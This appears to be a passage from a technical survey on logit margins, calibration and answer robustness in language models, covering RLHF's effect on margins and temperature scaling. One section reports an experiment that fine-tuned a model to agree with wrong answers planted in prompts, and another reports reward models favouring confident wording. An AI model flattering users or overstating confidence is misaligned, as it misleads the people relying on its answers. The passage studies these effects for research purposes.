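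The two exceptions had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. The logit margin was also worse at identifying which of their images could change label when each pixel moved by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Its AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.83 for these two models, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for the other 30. The model with the correlation of 0.43 had the third-highest accuracy under attack of the 19 models tested on the same images, so a robust model's logit margin isn't necessarily a good guide to which inputs are fragile. Training a small extra network on 5,000 images raised the two correlations to 0.57 and 0.62, but this requires measuring the input margins of those images first.

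The paper suggests that margin consistency arises when a network stretches distances by roughly the same factor everywhere, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. An upper limit on the stretching, known as a Lipschitz constant, is not enough, because it only guarantees a minimum number of steps before the answer can change. The margins of the two questions above shrink by 2 and 0.25 per step, so both stay within a limit of 2, yet ranking the questions by margin gives the opposite order from ranking them by distance.

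Papers also differ in how they define the logit margin. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines it as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is negative whenever the classifier is wrong. This margin combines correctness with stability, and computing it requires knowing the correct answer.

### Why text is harder than images

These correlations may not hold for an ordinary language model. Ngnawé and colleagues caution that input margins may mean little for fragile classifiers, because a tiny change can alter the label of every image. Adversarial training spreads out the images' margins, so that ranking them is meaningful. Training a model to predict text or follow instructions does not specifically teach it to keep its answer under every small change to a prompt.

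The input is also discrete, so a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Replacing one token makes the hidden state jump, and it may cross the boundary without ever landing on a tie. Counting replaced tokens gives only a crude measure of distance, because many questions share an input margin of one and can't be ranked against each other. Treating the tokens' internal vectors as continuous allows small changes, but most points between those vectors don't correspond to any text.

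The same number of edits can also change a question's meaning a lot or barely at all. Inserting "not" into the atmosphere question should change the answer, but replacing "makes up" with "constitutes" should not. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes count as small before they can define an input margin. Searching for the smallest change that alters the answer then takes a lot of computation. A question of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 5 million single-token replacements and about 12 trillion combinations of two. Researchers can test a sample of rewordings, but they may miss the closest one that changes the answer.

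All of this concerns a choice made at one token. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), discussed in a later section, aims to extend the boundary to generated text. For one-token answers, margin consistency is a hypothesis to test on a specified model, set of questions and kind of change.

### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, avoid the problem of discrete inputs by staying with the hidden state. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the state can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen amount ε. The formula is

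δ_TCB = ε / √( Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖² ), with μ = Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ.

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and μ is the probability-weighted average of the output vectors. The square root combines the rates of change of every probability with respect to every entry of h, so it measures how fast the probabilities respond to the state. Dividing ε by this square root gives the radius within which the whole list of probabilities changes by at most ε, as long as those rates stay roughly constant.

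The bound concerns the whole distribution, and a tie can leave that distribution almost unchanged. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p whose output vectors are 1 apart, the formula reduces to ε / (√2 × p(1 − p)). With ε = 1, it gives the following values.

| Logit margin | Distance to the tie | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 40.0 |

At a margin of zero, the slightest change can alter which token is most likely, but the bound is still 2.8. If the top token's probability falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the answer changes even though the probabilities are almost the same.

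The bound also rises when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. For N equally likely tokens whose output vectors are all at distance R from their average, the bound equals ε√N / R. With ε = 1, that is 1.4 / R for two tokens and 10 / R for a hundred. The bound is about seven times larger with a hundred tokens, even though the tokens are tied for first place in both cases.

This explains why the bound's correlation with the logit margin changed sign between two sets of prompts. On 309 diverse prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B, that correlation was −0.40, while the bound's correlation with the effective number of tokens (1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities) was 0.95. Flat distributions, which have large bounds and small margins, dominate this comparison. On 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the bound's correlation was 0.62 with the logit margin and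 0.08 with the effective number of tokens. Once one token has most of the probability, a larger margin makes the whole distribution harder to change, as in the table.

The experiments set ε to 1, although two lists of probabilities can differ by at most about 1.41 on this measure. A change of 1 is far too large for the constant-rate approximation, so the values are useful for comparing prompts but are not safe radii. The bound did well as a way of choosing prompts. Prompts chosen for both accuracy and a high bound had a worst-case accuracy of 0.65 under small changes, compared with 0.40 for prompts chosen for the probability they gave the target answer, and average accuracy was similar. The comparison does not include prompts chosen for a wide logit margin, so it doesn't show that the bound is better than the margin.

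A large bound is also not evidence that an answer is correct. On one school mathematics problem, a prompt with no worked examples produced a bound of 49,450 and a logit margin of 11.29, but the answer was always wrong.

### Scaling the margin by how much it moves

Comparing the logit margin with how much it usually moves gives an estimate of the chance that an ordinary change will alter the answer. Let m be the margin on the original prompt. We apply one kind of change several times, such as rewording the question, and measure the margin between the same two answers each time, recording it as negative if the other answer takes the lead. Let s be the standard deviation of the changes in m. The perturbation-scaled margin is m/s, which expresses the margin as a multiple of the typical change.

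If the changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and there are only two answers, the answer flips whenever a change takes away more than m. The probability of that is

P(flip) = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| m | s | m/s | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.02 |

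With s = 1.5, raising the margin from 0.5 to 3 cuts the probability of a flip from 0.37 to 0.02. But an answer with a margin of 0.5 is no more likely to flip than one with a margin of 3 if rewording moves its margin only a sixth as much.

This model is illustrative, and its assumptions can fail. Changes may push in one direction, as when every new version of a prompt hints at the other answer. If the hints lower the margin by 1 on average, a question with m = 3 and s = 1.5 flips with probability 0.09 instead of 0.02. Occasional very large changes would also make flips more common at wide margins than the normal distribution predicts, and a third answer could overtake the top one. The value of s applies only to the kind of change used to measure it, so an s measured by rewording does not apply to reordering the options.

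Estimating s for each question also takes many runs. With ten rewordings, an estimated m/s of 2 is compatible with true values from about 1.1 to 2.9, or flip probabilities from 14% down to 0.2%. Using one s for all questions takes fewer runs, but then m/s ranks them exactly as m does. The scaling improves the ranking only if the questions differ in sensitivity and the estimates are accurate enough to show which are more sensitive.

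The idea has close precedents in work on classifiers. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) measures the share of points around an input that get the same label as the input. For a linear classifier with two classes and normal noise of standard deviation σ in every entry of the input, this share is Φ(m / (σ‖w_i − w_j‖)). The denominator is s, so here the perturbation-scaled margin is the hyperplane distance divided by σ. In the earlier example with σ = 1, noise in the hidden state would put A ahead of B 0.6% of the time and C ahead of B 6.7% of the time, even though C starts with a lower logit than A.

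With more than two classes, one can't just add such probabilities, because the same noise may put two rivals ahead at the same time. Han and colleagues use a multi-dimensional normal distribution to avoid counting those cases twice. For nonlinear networks, one of their methods replaces ‖w_i − w_j‖ with the gradient of the margin, its steepest rate of change at the input. This takes much less computation than sampling, which needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each input to give a stable estimate on small image networks. The gradient-based estimate is good only where the margin changes at a nearly constant rate. In a test on language models described in a later section, a linearised estimate of the boundary did worse than the raw margin.

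*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) scores yes-or-no predictions from a group of models. It takes the distance between the models' average prediction and one half, then subtracts the average amount their predictions change when the input changes, instead of dividing by it.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove without assuming a normal distribution that a label can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. The smallest change that closes a margin of 3 lowers the leading logit by 1.5 and raises its rival by 1.5, and has length 2.12. The proof uses only the logits, so it also holds for a language model choosing among option letters.

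They turn this into a cut-off for image classifiers by applying six mild changes, such as blurring and small rotations, to a set of calibration images. For each image they take √2 times the largest change in the logits, then sort these values. With 99 images and a tolerance of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest value, and any new image with a larger margin passes as safe. The calibration images need no labels, and the new image needs only one run of the model. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the chance that it passes and its answer still flips is at most 5%. This guarantee held in all 84 runs. The 5% is a share of all new images, so if only 20% pass, up to a quarter of those that pass could still flip.

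Kalita and Singh also tested whether sensitivity helps to detect errors. Among unaltered images with similar margins, the size of the change in the logits predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than guessing. Their consistency score, which measures how stable the label and its confidence are under the six changes, was more useful for detecting images deliberately altered to mislead the classifier. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability.

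## What instruction tuning and RLHF do to the gap

The same question can have a margin of 0.4 in a base model and 3.4 in the chat model built from it. Either training has moved the answer away from the decision boundary, or it has increased margins in general. The two are easy to confuse because both raise the probability of the top answer. An equation for the ideal result of RLHF shows how each can happen.

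### What a reward adds to the margin

Let r(y) be the score that the reward model in RLHF gives to a reply y. Training for this score alone would move all the probability to the best-scoring reply, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, which is usually an instruction-tuned one. If π_ref(y) is the probability of a reply under the starting model and π(y) is its probability under the trained model, the goal is to maximise

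average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where both averages are over replies from the trained model. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. A large β keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. That is possible only if r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) has the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives

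π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where ∝ means that one still has to divide by the sum over all replies. That sum cancels between any two replies, so the logarithm of their odds is

new margin = old margin + (r₁ − r₂) / β.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, relies on the same relation. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) rearranges it to give the reward that a DPO model implies, β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

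Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, a margin of ln 1.5, or about 0.4, and β is 0.1. If A's reward is 0.3 higher than B's, training adds 3 to the margin, which becomes 3.4, and A's probability rises to 0.97. If A's reward is 0.1 lower than B's, the margin falls by 1 to −0.6, and B leads with a probability of 0.64. The two answers would tie if B's reward were about 0.04 higher than A's.

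Even a perfectly accurate reward makes the model overconfident. Suppose the starting model is calibrated, and that in a group of questions it can't tell apart, A is right on 60% and B on the rest. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.4. The difference of 0.2 adds 2 to the margin, which raises A's probability to 0.92, although A is still right only 60% of the time. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the same explanation without numbers: reinforcement learning favours putting probability on the most preferred answers over matching how often each answer occurs.

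### When the change is only a temperature

Since a temperature T divides every margin by T, training acts like one only if

r₁ − r₂ = β × (1/T − 1) × old margin

for every pair of answers. In other words, the reward difference has to be proportional to the old margin. The table applies three patterns of reward to the same three questions, with β at 0.1.

| Old margin | Reward difference of 0.3 × old margin | Reward difference of 0.3 for all | Reward differences of 0.3, −0.15 and 0 |
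|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

In the proportional case, every margin is four times as wide, which is the same as setting T to 0.25. A constant difference keeps the questions in the same order, but no single temperature can undo it, because the smallest margin has grown more than eightfold and the largest only two and a half times. The uneven rewards in the last column change the order. The question that was closest to a tie now has the widest margin, and the answer to the second question has reversed.

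The accurate reward in the earlier example is close to the proportional case. It multiplies the margin of a 60–40 question by 5.9 and the margin of a 90–10 question by 4.6, and it never changes the order. Rewards for tone, length or agreement with the user don't depend on the old margin in this way, so they can produce any of the three patterns.

In practice, developers stop training before it reaches the optimum. Each step also changes weights that affect every question, so training can't set each margin separately. The reward applies to the whole reply, so if a reply continues after the option letter, the letter's probability depends on the rewards of all the text that could follow it.

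A strong reward can have little effect outside the prompts it applies to. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was 1 for agreeing and −1 for contradicting, with β at 0.1. At the optimum, that difference of 2 would add 20 to the log-odds of agreeing, which multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. Calibration did not collapse as the title suggests, since after 750 steps the model's ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions had gone from 0.097 to 0.103, and a difference that large would often arise by chance (p = 0.38).

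This result doesn't show how far the run was from its optimum, because the reward concerned planted answers and the test used ordinary exam questions. One could measure that distance by taking two replies to a training prompt and comparing the change in the log-odds between them with their reward difference divided by β. Without such a measurement, the equation is a guide to the kinds of distortion to expect, but not to their size.

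### Six models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. They gave the tuned models each question twice, as plain text and inside the chat template. In both formats they read the probabilities of the four answer letters right after "Answer:", where a letter is a natural next token. This avoids most of the first-token problems described earlier.

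| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
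| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six tuned models were more accurate than their base versions but worse calibrated. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the chat template and 0.220 with it. Training accounts for about five sixths of the average increase, but the share varies between model families. The template accounts for about half of the increase in the two Llama models and almost none in Qwen3 4B. A temperature fitted to a Llama model without its template would therefore be wrong in chat, where the template is applied.

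The usual ECE uses only the probability of the answer the model chose, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, counting each option as right or wrong. This lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one letter every time and is right on 58.1% of questions has an ECE of 0.419 when only the chosen answer is scored. Scoring all four options gives 0.209, because three quarters of the probabilities are zeros and most of those options are wrong.

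The figure for Gemma 3 4B with the template, at the same accuracy, is 0.421. This fits the first method but not the second, so the table may cover only chosen answers. The comparison between rows still holds if the same method was used for all of them, but comparing these numbers with ECEs from other papers requires checking how each was computed.

If the table does cover chosen answers, Gemma 3 4B gave nearly all of its answers a probability close to 1, including the wrong ones. Its logit margins could still distinguish answers with almost the same probability, but the paper reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether they do.

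### Answers shown as the model's own

The chat template also affects how a model rates an answer it is given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a question with four options and presented one option as the answer, in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

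Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence over all four should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, for answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options and in GPT-5.2, where the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

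An "own" answer here means one placed in the assistant's turn. The researchers put each of the four options there, including those the model would not have chosen. A habit of flattering users would instead produce more confidence in the user's answers. The prompts for percentages and phrases also used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so some of the effect could come from that difference in wording.

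The remedy is to ask the model how confident it is in a new prompt, with its earlier answer included in the user's message. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

| Setting | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned model, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned model, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

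For phrases, the change brings the tuned models below the base models. For the probability of "true", it removes about half of the damage on average, but the effect varies widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.113 to 0.022, slightly better than its base version, while Qwen3 4B went only from 0.214 to 0.212.

Moving the answer to the user's turn changes the model's later judgement of that answer. It doesn't change the original margin between the option letters, so it doesn't show how close the model was to choosing another letter. It may also lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would reduce the ECE without making errors easier to find. The clearest sign that it does make errors easier to find is a group of wrong answers that got up to 60% confidence in the assistant's turn and almost none in the user's.

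### Instruction tuning or RLHF

Chat models have usually gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so comparing them with their base models can't separate the effects of the two. This explains much of an early disagreement about which one harms calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a loss of calibration after RLHF, and Tian and colleagues found the same when comparing Llama-2-70B with its chat version. They blamed RLHF, but the chat version had also been through instruction tuning.

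In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B to measure the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF separately. Instruction tuning generally raised the ECE, and more training usually raised it further. The ECE rose most with Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies generated by a GPT model, and less with conversations written by volunteers. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model and saw no significant further rise, even after three passes through the data.

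That null result may be due to LoRA rather than to RLHF being harmless. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA to save computation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and in their own instruction-tuning experiments it did much less harm than training all the weights.

Both studies concern models from 2023. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined Tülu 3, a newer family of open models built on Llama 3.1 8B. It compared the base model with the copies that Tülu 3's developers released after instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (covered in a later section). The margin at the first token widened at every stage. After the final stage, 3.83% of answers met the paper's test for a confident error, which was 13.7 times the base model's share and 37% higher than the share after DPO.

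These figures suggest that more than one stage does harm. If the last stage raised the share by 37%, instruction tuning and DPO together must have raised it about tenfold. The widening margin is weaker evidence than the errors, since a first-token margin can grow just because a model learns to start every reply with the same words.

In Sahoo's experiment, neither step changed calibration much. Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.097 before training, 0.099 with ordinary fine-tuning on trivia questions, and 0.103 with training for agreement. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely. The paper calls the starting model raw and pretrained, but also attributes the small effect to the resistance of an instruction-tuned model. The starting model corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts. If the model was already instruction-tuned, the experiment shows the effect of a little more training on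 a chat model and does not measure the effect of turning a base model into a chat model.

Reward models are one likely cause of overconfidence. Leng and colleagues took pairs of identical replies and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently ranked the reply with the high score higher, whether the reply was good or bad. When a worse reply had the high score and a better reply had the low one, the models ranked the worse reply higher far more often than when neither had a score.

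By the equation above, a bonus of 0.3 for sounding sure would add 3 to the log-odds of a confident wording over a hesitant one at β = 0.1. This changes the gap between two ways of stating the same answer without necessarily changing the gap between different answers, such as nitrogen and oxygen.

Grading can have a similar effect on the gap between answering and abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a reward does the same, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 more on average than abstaining, and at β = 0.1 its log-odds over "I don't know" rise by 3.

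Leng and colleagues also measured how RLHF alone changed calibration, using the confidence that models stated in words. They describe a general loss of calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, the ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because RLHF made the model more accurate while its stated confidence stayed high. For Mistral 7B answering without reasoning, the ECE rose in five of six comparisons, each time by less than 0.02.

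This evidence suggests that both steps are to blame, in proportions that depend on the training data and method. The evidence against instruction tuning is stronger because Zhu and colleagues observed its effect in isolation. There is little evidence about the newest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

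### Wider margins and reordered ones

A high ECE after tuning is consistent with every column of the table of rewards. If training only scaled up the margins, they still rank the questions as well as before, and a fitted temperature can recalibrate the probabilities. If the rewards were uneven, some of the ranking information is lost. Only a ranking measure such as AUROC, computed on the same questions before and after training, can distinguish these cases.

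Claims that tuning preserves the ranking often lack a measurement from before tuning. *The Alignment Tax* argues that RLHF squeezes token entropy into a narrow range, which ruins calibration but preserves the ranking. Its evidence is the high ECE and the AUROC of 0.599 mentioned in the first section, both from a tuned model. That AUROC shows that the tuned model's ranking is better than chance, but not how much tuning changed it. An AUROC of 0.60 before tuning would mean that nothing was lost, while 0.80 would mean that most of the useful ranking was lost. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) makes the more modest claim that chat models' probabilities remain informative on multiple-choice questions.

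In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One version learned from a larger model's correct solutions, one by reinforcement based on whether its final answers were right, and one by distillation, in which the larger model corrects the smaller model's own attempts token by token. Before each version wrote anything, they measured how concentrated its probability was on a few candidates for the first token. They then tested whether this score predicted which problems it would solve by majority vote over its attempts.

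*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports a comparable test of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct before and after reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The table shows the before and after results alongside two of Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B answering without reasoning.

| Source | Training and test | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
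| Li and colleagues | Larger model's solutions, mathematics | 0.594 | 0.526 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.594 | 0.320 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | Distillation, mathematics | 0.594 | 0.644 | – | – |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | Reinforcement learning, HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | Reinforcement learning, other question sets | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
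| Leng and colleagues | RLHF, CommonsenseQA | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.208 | 0.173 |
| Leng and colleagues | RLHF, SciQ | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

On HotpotQA, the ECE halved while the AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing. The ECE improved because accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7%, so a model that was sure of everything was wrong less often, though its confidence was no better at identifying the errors. Of the twelve comparisons for Llama 3 8B in Leng and colleagues, the AUROC rose in six and fell in six.

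The fall to 0.320 is the clearest change in ranking. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model was usually more confident on problems it failed than on those it solved. The score is still informative, because reversing it would give 0.680, better than the 0.594 before training. But someone who still sent the least confident cases to a larger model would now send mostly the wrong ones. Changing the temperature can't fix this, because a positive T never reverses the ranking. Detecting the reversal requires a labelled sample.

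These comparisons are limited evidence about the logit margin. All of them start from an instruction-tuned model, so they omit the step from base to chat, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the greatest rise in ECE. Li and colleagues scored the first token of a long solution, not the gap between two answers, and Leng and colleagues scored stated confidence. The direct test would be to compute the AUROC of the margin between option letters for a base model and its tuned version on the same questions. Anyone with both sets of weights can run this test in an afternoon, and it is worth doing before relying on a tuned model's margins to find errors.

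### Whether the answer has become harder to change

Whether a wider margin also makes an answer harder to change depends on which kind of stretching took place.

Suppose a question has a margin of 1 in the base model, and rewording it changes the margin with a standard deviation of 0.5. The perturbation-scaled margin is the ratio of the two, which is 2, and under the normal model of the previous section the answer flips about 2% of the time. If training acts as a temperature of 0.25, the margin and the standard deviation both become four times as large, at 4 and 2. The ratio is still 2 and the answer still flips about 2% of the time, because dividing all the logits by the same positive constant doesn't change which answer has the higher logit.

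If training instead adds a reward bonus of 0.3 to the same answer under every wording, the margin also becomes 4, but the changes caused by rewording keep their standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio of margin to standard deviation rises to 8, so rewording almost never flips the answer. The answer has moved away from the boundary, whether or not it is correct.

Both models would have a margin of 4. Telling them apart requires rewording the question and measuring how much the tuned model's margin changes. If the base model is available, an even simpler check is to give the base and tuned models the same rewordings and note which ones change each model's answer. This check needs no answer key. If training only changed the temperature, the same rewordings will change both models' answers.

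## Rescaling with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number T, chosen so that the resulting probabilities match how often the model is right. It is usually the first fix tried for an overconfident model because it is quick and doesn't change the model's weights. If tuning multiplied every margin by the same factor, setting T to that factor restores the original margins, but no choice of T affects how close an answer is to changing.

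### Fitting the temperature

1. Collect questions with known answers that the model has not trained on. Present them in the format and chat template of the intended use.
2. Compute the pooled logit of each option at a temperature of 1. Log-probabilities will do if a provider doesn't return logits.
3. For each candidate T, divide the pooled logits by T, apply softmax, and take the negative logarithm of the correct option's probability. The average over all questions is the log loss. Keep the T that makes it smallest.
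4. Check the calibration on new questions, including some from a different subject area.

Pooling comes before dividing by T, the reverse of the order for a sampler, because T only corrects the reported probabilities here. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that log-probabilities give the same corrected probabilities as logits, since the two differ only by a constant for each question.

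Suppose a model answers two-option questions with a margin of 4 every time and is right on 80% of them. At T = 1, it gives each answer a probability of 98.2%. A right answer then has a log loss of 0.018 and a wrong one 4.018, so the average is 0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 4.018 = 0.82, nearly all of it from the wrong answers. The average is smallest when the stated probability is 80%:

1 / (1 + exp(−4/T)) = 0.8, so 4/T = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and T ≈ 2.9.

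The log loss drops to 0.50. With only 100 questions, the accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, so T could be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.2. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 2.6 to 3.2.

Real questions have different margins, so a single T is a compromise between them. Suppose half the questions have a margin of 4 and the model gets 80% of them right, while the other half have a margin of 1 and it gets 70% right. Matching confidence to accuracy requires a T of 2.9 for the first half and 1.2 for the second. Minimising the log loss over all the questions gives a T of 2.6.

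| Margin | Accuracy | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 98% | 83% |
| 1 | 70% | 73% | 60% |

The ECE falls from 0.107 to 0.065, but the narrow-margin answers go from 3 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident. At the best T, the average of margin × (probability − accuracy) is zero, so questions with wide margins have more influence on T. For work on near-ties, the calibration of narrow-margin answers therefore needs a separate check.

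Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one question wrong. If it gets every question right, the best T is zero, which makes the model completely certain. A perfect score usually means that the question set was too small. One remedy is to require T to be at least 1. A best T at the top of the search range suggests that the correct options hardly score higher than the others on average.

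### What one temperature leaves unchanged

Dividing all margins by the same positive T does not change their signs or their order. The top answer to each question therefore stays the same, and no T can improve the AUROC of the margin.

The perturbation-scaled margin m/s also stays the same, because T divides both m and s, as in the earlier example of training that acts as a temperature. The same rewordings change the answer before and after the correction. A cut-off on m has to be divided by T too, so when T is 2.9, a cut-off of 2 becomes 0.69.

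With two options, a margin m and a temperature T, the top probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), so ranking questions by top probability gives the same order as ranking them by margin. With more than two options, the order by top probability can change with T.

| Logits | Margin | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, −20, −20 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 12, 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

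In the second question, all three rivals are far behind at T = 1. A higher temperature gives all three a substantial share of the probability, while the first question still has only one serious rival. The two questions' top probabilities switch order at T = 2 / ln 3, or about 1.8. The top probability ranks questions as the margin does at very low temperatures, and by how far the top logit is above the average logit at very high ones. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower the AUROC of the top probability, but it doesn't change the AUROC of the margin.

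For answers of several tokens, these results hold only if T divides the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose there are two possible tokens at each step, and "X" is a one-token answer with probability 40%. Its rival starts with the other token, at 60%, followed by a token with a probability of 70% given the first, so the rival leads by 42% to 40%. Applying T = 2 at each step lowers the rival's token probabilities to 55% and 60%, and "X" then leads by 45% to 33%. Mattei and Loureiro show a related effect in a two-token model, where raising the temperature at every step can make the text as a whole less varied.

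They also prove that any linear correction that preserves the top answer for every possible set of logits gives the same probabilities as temperature scaling with some T. A linear correction replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. A more flexible linear correction, such as a separate multiplier for each option letter, will change the top answer for some sets of logits.

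### Early results on tuned models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, applied a single temperature to a model that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's raw probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The same T worked on all three, which suggests that tuning had mostly scaled up the logit margins. They described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

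*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested whether models could reproduce the spread of opinion in surveys. Its ECE measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares of people who chose each answer, not whether an answer is correct. Temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.28 to 0.07 for GPT-4 and from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama 3 70B. These are best-case results because Meister et al. chose T using the true survey answers, separately for each dataset and prompting method.

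The weak result for Llama may come from how T was fitted. Meister and colleagues chose T to minimise the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Llama's average distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, while giving every option the same probability scored 0.363. A very high T makes the options almost equally likely, so the best T should have done at least that well. Either the search stopped too early, or some options had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that rescaling can't correct Llama's probabilities.

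### When the subject or the format changes

Two later papers tested temperature scaling on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which their developers had tuned on human preferences. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) fitted T on a mixture of exam, medical and elementary science questions, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. ECE fell for all four models, from 0.085 to 0.022 for Vicuna 7B but only from 0.133 to 0.116 for OLMo 2 7B. The subject changed only mildly between fitting and testing, since both sets contain science questions with lettered options.

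Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tried a larger change. They fitted one temperature on multiple-choice questions and another on Alpaca, the set of instructions and replies described earlier, then tested both on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | T from multiple choice | T from Alpaca | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, T from multiple choice | ECE, T from Alpaca |
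|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 2.18 | 0.53 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.98 | 1.48 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.44 | 2.00 | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

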